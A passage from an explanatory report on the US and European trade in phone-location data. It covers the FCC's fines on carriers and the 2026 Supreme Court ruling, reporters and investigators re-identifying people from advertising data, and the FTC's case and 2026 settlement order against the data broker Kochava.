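The second case showed that private buyers could get the same data. In *I Gave a Bounty Hunter $300. Then He Located Our Phone*, Joseph Cox (2019) of the news site Motherboard described a test on a T-Mobile phone whose owner had agreed to the tracking. Cox supplied the number and paid $300 through a contact in the bail industry. He got back a map of Queens, New York, with a circle a couple of blocks from the phone. The stated accuracy was about 500 metres. The phone showed no warning of the search.

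Most of the $300 was the middleman's markup. MicroBilt charged as little as $4.95 for a single lookup and about $12.95 for real-time updates, according to a price list that Motherboard obtained by posing as a customer. It sold to landlords, car dealers and the bail industry. MicroBilt told Cox that the request had come through a licensed bail bond company that had passed its initial checks and claimed to be assessing a loan. MicroBilt had no proof that the phone's owner had agreed to the lookup.

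T-Mobile later argued that the owner had consented. The FCC replied that he had consented to a journalist's test, which was not the consent that T-Mobile or its agents had to obtain before disclosing his location.

A 500-metre circle could tell a stalker which neighbourhood a former partner had moved to, and repeated lookups could show when she was away, though in a city the circle would not lead him to her front door. Cox's source said bounty hunters had used such services to track their girlfriends, but Cox could not identify a specific case. The test proves that a stranger could buy a location without the carrier noticing, but it doesn't show how many stalkers did so.

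### What the carriers changed

After the Securus story, the major carriers promised to stop this kind of sharing, and in June 2018 T-Mobile's chief executive pledged not to sell locations to "shady middlemen". MicroBilt was still selling locations seven months later. Two days after Cox's article appeared, AT&T announced that it would end all sales of real-time location to third parties. T-Mobile's programme closed on 8 February 2019, by the FCC's count 275 days after the Times report.

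T-Mobile said a sudden stop would have disrupted valuable services and put some people's lives at risk. This is a reasonable argument for keeping roadside assistance and medical alerts running, but a poor one for continuing the rest of the programme. The FCC pointed out that T-Mobile could have cut off the less critical services first. T-Mobile had also worked on a better way to obtain consent, but never put it into use.

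Carriers still measure where phones are, pass the locations to emergency services, and disclose them to police who present a valid legal demand. (*Chatrie v. United States* concerns police demands for location records held by Google.) The law still lets a carrier share a customer's location if the customer expressly consents, but courts have now considered how the carrier must check that consent. According to Wireless Estimator's *'Tracking device' ruling*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted in August 2025 that the FCC could require carriers to verify consent instead of relying on trust alone.

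Ending these programmes did not stop apps from sending out locations through SDKs or real-time bidding. Those records come from the phone, and the FCC's case concerned only what carriers did with their own customers' data.

### The fines and the argument over juries

The FCC proposed fines in February 2020 and imposed them on 29 April 2024. In its 2024 announcement, the FCC said it had found that all four carriers continued to sell access without reasonable safeguards even after they learned about the sheriff. The fines below, from Glickman's *FCC Fines Wireless Carriers for Sharing Customer-Location Data*, total $196.5 million.

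| Carrier | Fine | Appeals court ruling, 2025 | Refund claim, as of 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | $80.1 million | D.C. Circuit upheld it | Supreme Court refused to help |
| AT&T | $57.3 million | Fifth Circuit cancelled it | hearing set for 2 February 2027 |
| Verizon | $46.9 million | Second Circuit upheld it | Supreme Court refused to help |
| Sprint, part of T-Mobile since 2020 | $12.2 million | D.C. Circuit upheld it | pursued with T-Mobile's |

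The FCC calculated the fines by counting a separate violation for each outside company that still had access after a 30-day grace period following the Times report. It first proposed fining T-Mobile $91.6 million, but lowered the figure after T-Mobile corrected some dates and pointed out that eight companies had been counted twice.

Two commissioners dissented. One, Brendan Carr, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024) that the location services had been valuable to consumers for more than a decade and that the sheriff had rightly gone to jail.

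Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile, Sprint Can't Shake $92 Million Location Data Fine* (2025) reports that the two carriers did not deny that companies with access to the location data had failed to get consent. The carriers argued that the law did not cover what had happened, but they lost.

AT&T and Verizon took a different objection to the Supreme Court. They argued that the FCC had investigated them, found the facts, declared them liable and set the penalty, all without a jury. The US Constitution's Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil suits over more than $20. The carriers said the FCC had done what the Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from doing in *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024, which was to impose civil penalties through an in-house process. The Fifth Circuit had accepted this argument in AT&T's case. The Second Circuit had rejected it in Verizon's because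 an FCC order could not by itself force anyone to pay.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts's answer to the carriers had two steps:

1. **The order creates no duty to pay.** The FCC cannot seize a company's property to collect a fine, and an unpaid fine earns no interest. Nor can the FCC hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.
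2. **A jury decides before the government can collect.** The Justice Department has to sue within five years of the order. At that trial the government must prove its case from the beginning, as if the FCC had never found any facts.

Roberts thought *Jarkesy* supported the FCC because the SEC's penalties had been enforceable at once. The carriers also complained that an order damages a company's reputation while the company waits for a trial that may never happen. Roberts replied that an ordinary lawsuit or criminal charge can do the same, and that nobody thinks this violates the right to a jury.

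Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that this reading of the law should govern future cases. He dissented because the carriers had no reason to expect it in 2024. The FCC had written in its orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and had then maintained that it needed no jury. Several courts had also limited what a company could dispute in a collection suit, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one. AT&T and Verizon had paid under protest and gone to court, which Thomas said courts usually encourage.

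His objection is reasonable on grounds of fairness to the two companies, and the majority did not reject it outright, leaving open whether the orders had misled the carriers into paying and whether they could get their money back. The Court ruled only on the procedure for fining the carriers and did not decide whether selling the locations had been legal.

The carriers soon asked for refunds. They had paid because they believed they had to before they could appeal (Broadband Breakfast, *Verizon, T-Mobile Want Refunds on Location Data Fines*). The Supreme Court rejected Verizon's request on 17 August, without explanation (Fox Business, *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*), and T-Mobile's on 7 December (Neenan, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*). AT&T still has a chance because the Court sent its case back to the Fifth Circuit.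 The FCC opposes that refund too, although Carr, now its chairman, voted against the fine (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*).

### Eight years from exposure to ruling

The Supreme Court ruled eight years after the Times exposed Securus and seven years after the carriers closed their programmes. The FCC caused more of the delay than the courts did. It took more than four years to finalise its proposed fines, and the courts took just over two years after that.

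The carriers stopped selling location data before the FCC proposed the fines, so the fines cannot have persuaded them to stop. They stopped after two rounds of press reports and pressure from Senator Ron Wyden. A company considering a similar business today might conclude that it could earn money for years before it had to pay a fine.

The June ruling may make that wait cheaper. Companies had long treated FCC orders as demands for immediate payment, but the government now concedes that they can withhold payment during litigation without legal consequences, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. If the Justice Department never sues, they don't have to pay at all. But the ruling also removed a constitutional objection that companies had used against the FCC in settlement talks. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Fine Powers* said the ruling put the agency's enforcers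 "in the driver's seat". Which effect is stronger will depend largely on how often the Justice Department is willing to go to trial.

The fines also do little to help the people whose locations the carriers sold, because the money goes to the government. T-Mobile could not work out which of its customers the Securus service had affected. It asked Securus for their identities, and Securus refused.

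## People picked out from advertising data

Advertising data, unlike a carrier lookup, doesn't start from a known phone number, so someone has to work out whose phone the records describe. Since 2019, reporters, campaigners and a privacy company have repeatedly done this, mostly with a map and public directories.

Brokers say this should not happen because their records contain no names, they vet their buyers, and their contracts forbid misuse such as re-identification (linking a nameless record to a particular person). In The Markup's *How Abortion Ruling Spurred Federal Action Against the Location Data Industry* (2024), the president of Outlogic, X-Mode's successor, said the company's contracts had always barred customers from associating its data with sensitive places such as healthcare facilities, and that a long FTC investigation had found no misuse. But customers who misuse location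 data do so on their own computers, where a broker would not normally see it.

### The New York Times file

*Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy* (Thompson and Warzel, 2019) describes a location-data company's file of more than 50 billion positions from over 12 million phones in several large US cities, recorded over some months of 2016 and 2017. People who were not authorised to share the file gave it to the two New York Times writers. It contained no names, email addresses or even advertising IDs.

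Much of the work was manual. The writers filtered the file by time and place, watched the remaining dots move across a map, and compared the places where a phone stopped with public information such as home addresses. In most cases a home and an office were enough to identify someone, because hardly anyone else travels between the same two buildings every day. (Researchers have measured how few points single out a trace.)

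A senior Defense Department official was identified by following his phone from the 2017 Women's March in Washington to his house in Virginia. His wife's phone was also at the house and had been at the march. Another phone belonged to Ben Broili, a Microsoft engineer who spent a Tuesday afternoon at Amazon's main campus and started a job at Amazon the next month. Identifying him took minutes. Broili confirmed the finding and said it was "weird" that strangers could see where he lived and worked.

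The writers named nobody without permission and reported no harm to anyone in the file. They concentrated on people in powerful positions, whose homes and workplaces are easier to look up than most people's, and did not say how often they failed to identify someone. Their work therefore shows that naming someone can be quick, but not what share of the 12 million phones they could have matched to a name.

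Removing the names did little to protect these people. Vetting and contracts made no difference, because the file was leaked, not sold. Thompson and Warzel warned that little would stop an analyst at a company holding such data from tracking a former partner, though they reported no such case.

### The priest and the dating app

In July 2021 a Catholic news site, The Pillar, used similar records against Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, then general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. *Pillar Investigates* (2021) attributed a phone to him and reported that it had sent signals from the gay dating app Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and had been located at gay bars. Burrill resigned before the article appeared. He later sued Grindr under his own name.

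The Pillar had two 26-week sets of records from a data vendor, and hired a consulting firm to check that they were genuine. To find Burrill's phone, The Pillar looked for a device that was regularly at the conference's headquarters and staff residence and also at meetings he attended. The same device had been at his family's lake house, near relatives' homes, and at a flat in his home town where he was listed as a resident. Many people would have visited one of these places, but very few other than Burrill had reason to visit them all.

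A stalker usually knows the person and wants to find their address. The Pillar already knew where Burrill lived and worked, so it used those places to find his phone in advertising data and then see where else the phone went. A former partner with access to such data could use the person's old address to find their phone, then use the phone's location to find the new address.

The Pillar did not name its vendor. In The Washington Post, Boorstein and Kelly (2023) reported that a Denver non-profit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had spent at least $4 million on a project to identify priests who used dating apps. The reporters relied on internal reports, a recording of the group's president, Jayd Henricks, and two people who knew the project. According to one of the internal reports, the data came from brokers who had got it from advertising exchanges. The group looked for phones that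 were at a priests' residence for several nights or ran a dating app for days in a row inside a church building. Henricks then took the results to bishops, who knew where their priests lived and could help identify the phones' owners.

Accounts differ on whether the group supplied The Pillar with data. Boorstein and Kelly's sources said some of the same men were involved in exposing Burrill. Burrill alleges in his 2024 lawsuit, *Burrill v. Grindr Complaint for Damages*, that the group bought his data and forwarded it. Henricks denied sharing information with The Pillar, according to The Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*.

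Burrill lost his post, and a colleague described his "intense emotional distress". In June 2022 his bishop put him in charge of a parish. Burrill was harmed without proof of what he had done. The Pillar alleged "serial sexual misconduct", but the records showed when and where someone had used the app, not whether he had talked to or met anyone.

The case also tests the assurance about buyers. The Denver group was a real organization with lawyers advising it on privacy law, and Henricks said it had bought the data in an ordinary way. Any ban on re-identification in its contracts did not stop it from approaching more than a dozen bishops, and the project continued for at least a year after Burrill's resignation. Grindr said it had stopped sharing locations with advertisers in early 2020, but it could not recall the records already sold.

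### The free trial of Locate X

Babel Street, a company in Virginia, sells a phone-tracking tool called Locate X to government agencies and their contractors. A user marks an area on a map to see which phones have been there, and can then follow one of them elsewhere. The positions are a few days old, according to Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about computer crime.

In 2024 a private investigator got a free two-week trial of Babel Street's phone-location tool. He worked for Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps people, many of them New Jersey police officers, get their details removed from brokers' files. The salesperson told him that only the government and its contractors could use the tool. When he replied, truthfully, that he was thinking of doing government contract work, he was told that this was "good enough" and that "they don't actually check". He then searched around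 a mosque, a high school and an abortion clinic, and nobody from Babel Street questioned it.

Atlas had sued 151 brokers that year, so it has an interest in making them look bad. But it showed its screen recordings to five news outlets, and Babel Street did not answer the reporters' questions.

In one recording, the investigator picked out phones in a New Jersey courthouse car park reserved for jurors, then followed one to a home over several days. Someone who wanted to threaten a juror would need little more information. But nobody confirmed that the phone belonged to a juror, and the recording did not show its owner's name.

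The investigator also found more than 700 devices that had been at a Florida abortion clinic over three years. One had been there only once. 404 Media's *Inside the U.S. Government-Bought Tool That Can Track Phones at Abortion Clinics* reported that it came from a house in Alabama and stayed about two hours. Krebs on Security described a round trip from a home in Alabama, but NOTUS's *It’s Possible to Track Someone’s Personal Phone to an Abortion Clinic* reported that the phone went on to a house in Mississippi. The owner might have lived in Mississippi and collected a passenger in Alabama, or lived in Alabama and visited someone in Mississippi. A NOTUS reporter used free people-search sites to guess the owner's identity from the two addresses, but did not publish the guess. A wrong guess could lead someone to harass a person who had never been near the clinic.

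Locate X automated much of what the Times writers had done by hand. It highlighted the places where a phone spent the most time and listed other phones that were often near it. People still chose the targets and supplied the names.

The investigator also looked for two of Atlas's clients, Scott and Justyna Maloney, who are married police officers in Rahway, New Jersey. He could not find Scott's iPhone with certainty, but Justyna's appeared nearly 100,000 times over several months. The only app on her phone that used its location was one from the department store Macy's. Macy's said it shared locations with a limited number of partners and had no connection with Babel Street. Her phone could also have led someone to her husband, because they live together.

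The Maloneys had already been victims of harassment that did not involve Locate X. In 2023 a video of Justyna on duty spread online, and strangers sent the family death threats. Atlas Data Privacy Corporation's *Complaint* (2024) says people posted the threats alongside links to broker websites that listed the family's address and phone numbers. Weeks later, police arrested two armed men near the house. Atlas's lawsuit against Babel Street also concerns names and addresses in people-search products, because the New Jersey law behind it does not appear to cover location records without names.

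### The Databroker Files

In July 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk began publishing the Databroker Files, based on 3.6 billion phone positions recorded in Germany over about two months of 2023. Datastream Group, a Florida broker, had given the reporters the data as a free sample of a subscription that cost about $14,000, for which it promised fresh positions from phones around the world. Datarade, a Berlin marketplace, had put the reporters in touch with the broker.

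In *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, Meineck and Dachwitz explain how the team put names to some of the phones. A home address led to an entry in the telephone directory, and the person's social-media page confirmed the workplace. The team identified a senior ministry official who dealt with security and an employee of a German secret service, among others. Dachwitz later found his own data in a similar free sample. He had allowed a weather app to use his location.

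The 2024 data contained about 11 million device identifiers, but some identifiers and times were wrong, so the true number of phones was probably lower. The 2025 instalment, *Targeting the EU*, explains that brokers sometimes attach fake advertising IDs to real positions to make a dataset look larger. The fake IDs can mislead a buyer about which phone went where, but the buyer can still see a house where positions cluster every night.

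For that instalment, the team and partners in Belgium, France and the Netherlands analysed two free samples with 278 million positions in Belgium. Sensitive buildings in Brussels appeared often:

| Site | Devices | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission headquarters | 264 | about 2,000 |
| European Parliament | 756 | about 5,800 |
| NATO headquarters | 543 | 9,600 |

The reporters found the private addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Addresses were easiest to find when the person lived in a detached house with a name on the doorbell. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their home, their workplace and their movements. The data covered some people better than others. A digital-rights campaigner gave the reporters her advertising ID, but they found only one location for her. For a journalist at the Belgian newspaper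 L'Echo, they found his home and a holiday destination.

A free sample undermines the claim that only vetted customers see such data. In a preliminary review, Berlin's data protection commissioner found that the German marketplace may not fall under the EU's data protection law, because it introduces buyers to sellers without handling the records itself. The European Commission responded to the 2025 findings by giving its staff new advice on advertising settings. In 2026 the reporters found that at least two German state criminal police offices had bought such data, according to heise online's *Advertising tracking*.

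### The Gravy Analytics breach

On 4 January 2025 a hacker used a stolen access key to enter the online storage of Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel had supplied Babel Street. Gravy's Norwegian parent company, Unacast, had to report the breach to Norway's regulator. *Geolocation data brokers*, a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, describes a sample of about 30 million records that a researcher analysed. The records came from 3,455 Android apps, and most dated from the first days of January. The hacker claimed to have 10 terabytes of data, which could mean more than 200 billion records.

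Unlike the Times file, this one contained advertising IDs, so anyone who held it could try to match it with other companies' lists. Without using those lists, the researcher followed one phone from Columbus Circle in New York to a home in Tennessee and, the next day, to the house of the owner's parents. He found the mother's name and the late father's military service in public sources.

Kaspersky does not report that anyone used the stolen records to find or hurt a person. The breach matters because no contract binds a thief, and Gravy could not get the records back. (The FTC had announced its case against the company a month earlier.)

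### Journalists and soldiers in 2026

The exiled Egyptian journalist Basma Mostafa lives in Berlin, where people have followed and threatened her. A March statement by Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, describes a campaign of intimidation in which someone published her home address and threatened her children. In April, German media reported that a free sample of commercial location data showed her home and other places she visited. She fears that the Egyptian authorities used such data to track her, according to *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, an August 2026 report by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). The Egyptian embassy did not answer CPJ's questions.

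Mostafa's case is the closest of these to stalking. She received documented threats, and her movements were in data that strangers could get, but no public evidence shows that the people who threatened her had that data. They could have followed her home or learned her address from an acquaintance.

CPJ also spoke to someone who said he had refused a request to track a US-based journalist. The reporter Byron Tau, who had interviewed the same person, said the intended target was a White House correspondent who had obtained embarrassing information during Donald Trump's first term. A refusal by a professional who has the means to track someone offers less protection than a rule that would have stopped him.

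Penlink, a Nebraska company, sells location tracking to governments. It told the Committee to Protect Journalists that it vets customers outside the United States, filters out sensitive locations and forbids customers to use its products to abuse human rights. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that customers of Penlink's Webloc tool had included Hungarian intelligence and police in El Salvador. Penlink disputed Citizen Lab's findings. Journalists have been targets of surveillance in both countries. No published evidence shows that either customer used Webloc against a journalist, but the choice of customers gives reason to doubt Penlink's vetting.

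US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) quotes the letter from a Reuters report of 28 May. The Techdirt headline also says that enemies use the data to kill US troops, but the quoted passage mentions no deaths and does not say whether the reports proved correct. Ukrainian soldiers have recognised their own positions in commercial records, according to DW, which broadcast a documentary on the Databroker Files in April. This makes the threat plausible but does not show that anyone used the records in an attack.

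### Why proven stalking cases are rare

Only Burrill's case links advertising data to lasting harm to a particular person, and the harm was public exposure rather than stalking. The Times writers, the German team, Atlas and the researcher who studied the Gravy sample were all demonstrating a risk. No court in any of these cases found that a stalker had used advertising data to locate a victim. Justin Sherman, a privacy scholar, told Boorstein and Kelly that domestic abusers had accessed data about their victims, but the article gives no example and does not specify whether he meant phone locations.

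Such stalking may be uncommon. Atlas found that access to large collections typically cost $10,000 to $50,000 a year, and estimated that it could locate about 80% of Android phones but only 25% of iPhones with the data it acquired. Joseph Cox, who exposed the carriers' $300 lookup, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning up. A partner who can hide a tag in a car gets more current location data for less money. The price is a weaker barrier than it looks, though, because both the German reporters and Atlas's investigator got access for free.

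In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington showed that an advertiser who knew a phone's advertising ID and the apps its owner used could use ads to learn when the phone came near a chosen place. One of them, Paul Vines, told CPJ in late 2025 that this had not fundamentally changed. A stalker would first have to find out the phone's advertising ID.

If a stalker used such data, the victim would have almost no way to find out, because searching a broker's database leaves nothing on her phone, as the technologist Jurre van Bergen told CPJ. Proof of a purchase would be in the broker's customer records and search logs, but the police would first have to suspect that a broker was involved and then work out which one.

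## Kochava and the profiling of people by the places they visit

Babel Street's customers had to look at a map and judge for themselves what a visit to a clinic meant. Other companies draw such conclusions automatically for millions of phones and sell the resulting lists as audience segments. The best-documented example is Kochava, a data broker in Sandpoint, Idaho. The FTC sued it in August 2022 for selling location data that could reveal visits to clinics, shelters and places of worship. The case ended in June 2026 with a court order that restricts such sales. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has decided whether they were true.

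### What the FTC said Kochava sold

The fullest account of the business is the FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). It describes four products:

| Product | Contents | Size, according to Kochava |
|---|---|---|
| Location feed | Advertising ID, coordinates, time and IP address | 125 million users a month |
| Database Graph | Names, addresses, phone numbers, advertising IDs, and traits such as ethnicity and number of children | over 300 million people in the US |
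| App Graph | Which apps someone used, when, for how long, and what they spent | over 275,000 apps |
| Audience segments | Lists of advertising IDs grouped by trait or interest | 11.4 million devices in "Expecting Parents" alone |

The location feed held more than 90 positions a day for the average phone, or about one every 15 minutes. Many were accurate to within 10 metres. The newest were a day old, so the feed could show where a woman had slept the night before but not where she was at that moment.

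A subscription to the feed cost $25,000 on Amazon's online marketplace for data. Until about June 2022, Kochava also offered a free sample there that covered the previous seven days. One day of the sample contained over 327 million records from about 62 million devices. According to the FTC, an applicant could give a personal email address, enter "self" as the company and describe the intended use as "business". Kochava had approved such requests within 24 hours without asking anything further.

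In the sample, the FTC found a phone that had been at a women's reproductive health clinic and traced it to a single-family house. Another phone appeared to have spent the night at a shelter for at-risk pregnant women and new mothers. A violent former partner could use such a record to find someone who had fled from him, although the FTC did not allege that anyone had used Kochava's data in this way.

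Kochava denied that customers could combine its products to identify the person behind a phone's movements. It told the court that the feeds were not linked. The FTC pointed to Kochava's marketing, which offered to tie advertising IDs to a single person through an email address or phone number. The settlement left this dispute unresolved.

### How a visit becomes a trait

A company can turn location traces into an audience segment in five steps:

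1. Software compares a phone's coordinates with a database of buildings to find the name of the place. An error of ten metres can move a patient from a clinic to the café next door, and coordinates seldom show which floor she was on.
2. The software infers the purpose of the visit from its time, length and frequency. Someone who spends eight hours at a cancer clinic every weekday probably works there. Someone who stays for 40 minutes every third week is more likely to be a patient, but she may be driving her mother to appointments.
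3. The company assigns a trait, such as "cancer patient", to every phone whose visits fit the pattern.
4. It trains a model on people whose trait it already knows, perhaps from an app they use or a form they filled in. The model learns which other details, such as age, shopping habits and installed apps, are more common among these people than among everyone else.
5. The model scores the other phones in the database, and the company adds those with the highest scores to the list. Advertisers call the result a lookalike audience. Some of the people in it may never have been near the clinic.

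The FTC's complaint describes segments that Kochava built from the places people visited and the apps they used. It does not allege that Kochava trained a lookalike model. Kochava could do much of the profiling with simple rules. For instance, it identified someone's home by looking at where their phone rested between 10 pm and 6 am, excluding known businesses.

Such rules can mislabel people. Kochava built one version of "Expecting Parents" from the use of pregnancy, ovulation and menstruation apps, so the list could include a woman tracking her periods to avoid pregnancy. One of Kochava's customers sold a segment called "Likely Republican Voter", which drew on visits to Republican political events and conservative venues. A reporter or caterer at a rally could get the same label as the candidate's supporters.

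In November 2025, Kochava settled a private class action over the same conduct. According to Proskauer, the terms include restrictions on using data for machine learning.

### How often the label is wrong

In an invented example, visitors carry 1,000 phones into a shared medical building over a month, and 50 of these belong to patients with a particular illness. A rule flags every phone that made at least two visits of 30 to 90 minutes. It flags the phones of 40 of the 50 patients, but also those of 95 other people, some of whom were seeing a dentist on the floor above.

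| | Has the illness | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged phones with the correct label is

40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%.

An advertiser may be satisfied with this. Picking 135 of the phones at random would have reached about seven patients, so the rule reaches almost six times as many for the same money. But it also wrongly labels 95 people as patients, and a buyer who sees only the list cannot tell them from the 40 real ones.

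The labels become less reliable when the company extends the list to people who never visited the building. Suppose a lookalike model has the same error rates, identifying 80% of patients and wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. In a town of 100,000 people, of whom 500 have the illness, it would flag 400 patients and 9,950 others. Fewer than 4% of the labels would be correct. The company could require a higher score before adding anyone, but would then miss more patients.

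### Why the first complaint failed and the second survived

The FTC sued under a law that bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The first complaint dealt only with coordinates and advertising IDs. It argued that Kochava injured people both by enabling others to track and harm them and by invading their privacy.

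Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the FTC's lawsuit against Kochava in May 2023. In his *Memorandum Decision and Order*, he accepted that both harm by buyers of the data and the loss of privacy itself could in principle count as injury. But the FTC had said only that buyers "could" use the data to hurt someone, without saying how likely this was. He also found that the loss of privacy the FTC described was not severe enough. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court saw no substantial injury to individuals if buyers mostly used the data for overall statistics and never connected it to a particular person.

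Winmill let the FTC amend its complaint, and it filed a longer version that June. This version added the named profiles, app records and audience segments. The legal news site Lawfare observed that it also placed more emphasis on how easily buyers could identify people.

To show that harm was likely, the FTC described cases in which someone had already used similar data against people. One was the exposure of Monsignor Burrill, whom the complaint did not name. In another, a broker sent advertisements to "abortion-minded women", whom it identified because their phones had been in or near the waiting rooms of reproductive health clinics. The Massachusetts attorney general took action against that broker. A different group collected the advertising IDs of women who had visited Planned Parenthood and similar places, and showed them anti-abortion advertisements. Some reportedly led to websites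 promoting a scientifically unsupported way to "reverse" an abortion. The group's advertisements received 14.3 million views.

Kochava objected that none of these cases involved its own data. Winmill replied in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) that this "misses the point", because the harm done with similar data made it more likely that Kochava's data would cause harm too. He also rejected the argument that only third parties would be to blame. A seller can cause injury, in the legal sense, by creating a significant risk that someone else will do harm. The same reasoning could apply to a broker whose customer turned out to be a stalker.

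Winmill had earlier noted that conclusions drawn from location alone can be unreliable. He thought this mattered less now, because the FTC alleged that Kochava itself drew conclusions and used more than location. He wrote that daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment "leaves little to the imagination". In February 2024, he therefore let the case continue. At this stage, as in the AirTag lawsuit, the court had to assume that the allegations were true.

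The FTC amended the complaint again that July to add Kochava's subsidiary Collective Data Solutions. Kochava had transferred at least part of its broker business to the subsidiary around July 2023, while the case was under way.

### What the 2026 order requires

The FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to approve a settlement with Kochava, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026). The agency filed it on 4 May 2026, and Judge Winmill signed it on 25 June. The resulting order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), lasts ten years and contains no fine.

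The order bars Kochava and its subsidiary from selling or sharing precise location data linked to sensitive locations. These are medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare providers, shelters and social services for homeless people or survivors of domestic violence, and military or federal law-enforcement sites. The companies may share such data only if they deal directly with the person, she has expressly consented, and the data is used to provide something she asked for. This exception should rarely apply, since Kochava bought its location data from other brokers.

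The ban leaves several gaps for someone trying to stay hidden:

- It covers only places on a list that the subsidiary itself compiles and must review every three months.
- Private homes are not on the court's list of sensitive locations.
- If a clinic shares a building with a shop, the companies may link a phone to the shop. A buyer who knows the building could still guess where the phone's owner was going.
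- Data that federal agencies use for national security does not count as precise location data, and neither does a position blurred to a radius of at least 1,850 feet, about 560 metres.

The consent rules cover more data than the ban does. The subsidiary must check that people agreed to the collection and use of all the location data it gets from suppliers, and stop using any data for which it cannot confirm this, whether the phone was at a clinic, a café or a house. Kochava must do the same before it sells such data again. If the checks work, someone who never agreed should disappear from the feed altogether. But the companies have to rely on what suppliers tell them, much as T-Mobile relied on its aggregators.

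A suitable consent screen has to do more than the one Kochava showed a prospective customer. That screen, from another company's app, said "Let's get you some cash" and asked for the user's location to show nearby offers, but did not mention Kochava. Under the order, express consent requires a clear notice, separate from the privacy policy, of what data the company collects and why. For data from suppliers, the companies can also accept a looser form of consent, in which people "specifically consent" to the collection, use and disclosure of their data.

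People can withdraw their consent or have Kochava and its subsidiary delete their location data within 30 days. The companies must also either tell people who received the data or pass deletion requests on to the buyers. But to use these rights, people first have to find out that one of the companies may have their data.

The companies had until late September 2026 to deal with location data collected earlier without express consent. They could confirm that people had agreed, unlink the data from individuals, or make it non-sensitive. They also had to notify customers who had received such data in the previous two years. The order does not bind those customers, so their copies may still exist.

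### Whether the order is weaker than earlier ones

The FTC had already settled with four other companies that traded in location data. The table compares the main terms.

| Company and year of final order | Alleged conduct | Ban | Consent | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, 2024 | Sold data that revealed visits to sensitive places | No sale or use of sensitive location data | Express consent, for a service the person requested | Old data, unless people consented or the company removes the link to them or to sensitive places |
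| InMarket, 2024 | Sorted app users into advertising segments without properly telling them | No sale of any precise location data | Express consent in its own apps, checks on other apps | Old data, with similar exceptions |
| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Sold lists of people who had, for example, attended events about breast cancer | No sale or use of sensitive location data, except for some security and police work | Checks on suppliers | Old data, with similar exceptions |
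| Mobilewalla, 2025 | Kept data from advertising auctions and sold visits to sensitive places | No sale or use of sensitive location data, including data that identifies a private home | Checks on suppliers | On request |
| Kochava, 2026 | Sold movements, named profiles and segments | No sale or sharing of sensitive location data | Express consent, for a service the person requested, and checks on suppliers | On request; companies may keep old data if they make it non-sensitive |

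Three former federal consumer-protection officials welcome the Kochava settlement in *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, but compare it unfavourably with X-Mode's. X-Mode's list of sensitive places also includes prisons, union offices, organisations that serve particular ethnic groups, and services for refugees and immigrants. The officials are mistaken in saying that the Kochava order dropped schools and childcare. The order still covers both, and it adds military and federal law-enforcement sites.

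Their second objection is that the order bans the sale of sensitive location data but not its use. A broker can put someone into a health segment and use that label to choose which advertisements or prices she sees, without giving anyone the underlying data. The consent rules narrow this gap, because the companies may not use supplier data without confirmed consent, but someone who agreed to a vaguely worded consent screen can still be profiled this way.

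The critics also say that Kochava may keep data for too long. X-Mode has to delete personal data it no longer needs for the original purpose, whereas Kochava and its subsidiary only have to publish a timetable. The order explicitly bans indefinite storage only for new types of data, not for the types they already collect.

Lawyers who advise companies see less of a retreat. Proskauer considers the order largely in line with the earlier settlements, although its relief is somewhat narrower and it lasts less than the 20 years of comparable orders. White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* calls the order one of the FTC's most detailed and demanding on location data. The FTC also had reason to settle, because the court had already dismissed its case once and the agency might have won nothing at trial.

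When he was a commissioner, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected that parts of the Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla settlements were too broad. But he agreed that a company breaks the law if it sorts people into categories using data collected without their consent and then sells those categories. If consent matters most, a shorter list of sensitive places is a smaller loss.

Debating which places belong on the list may not help prevent stalking. The three former officials point out that a stalker who can learn a woman's routine from a week of coffee-shop visits does not need to know that she visited a shelter. InMarket's order addresses this most directly because it bans the sale of precise location data from every kind of place.

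### Health predictions still for sale

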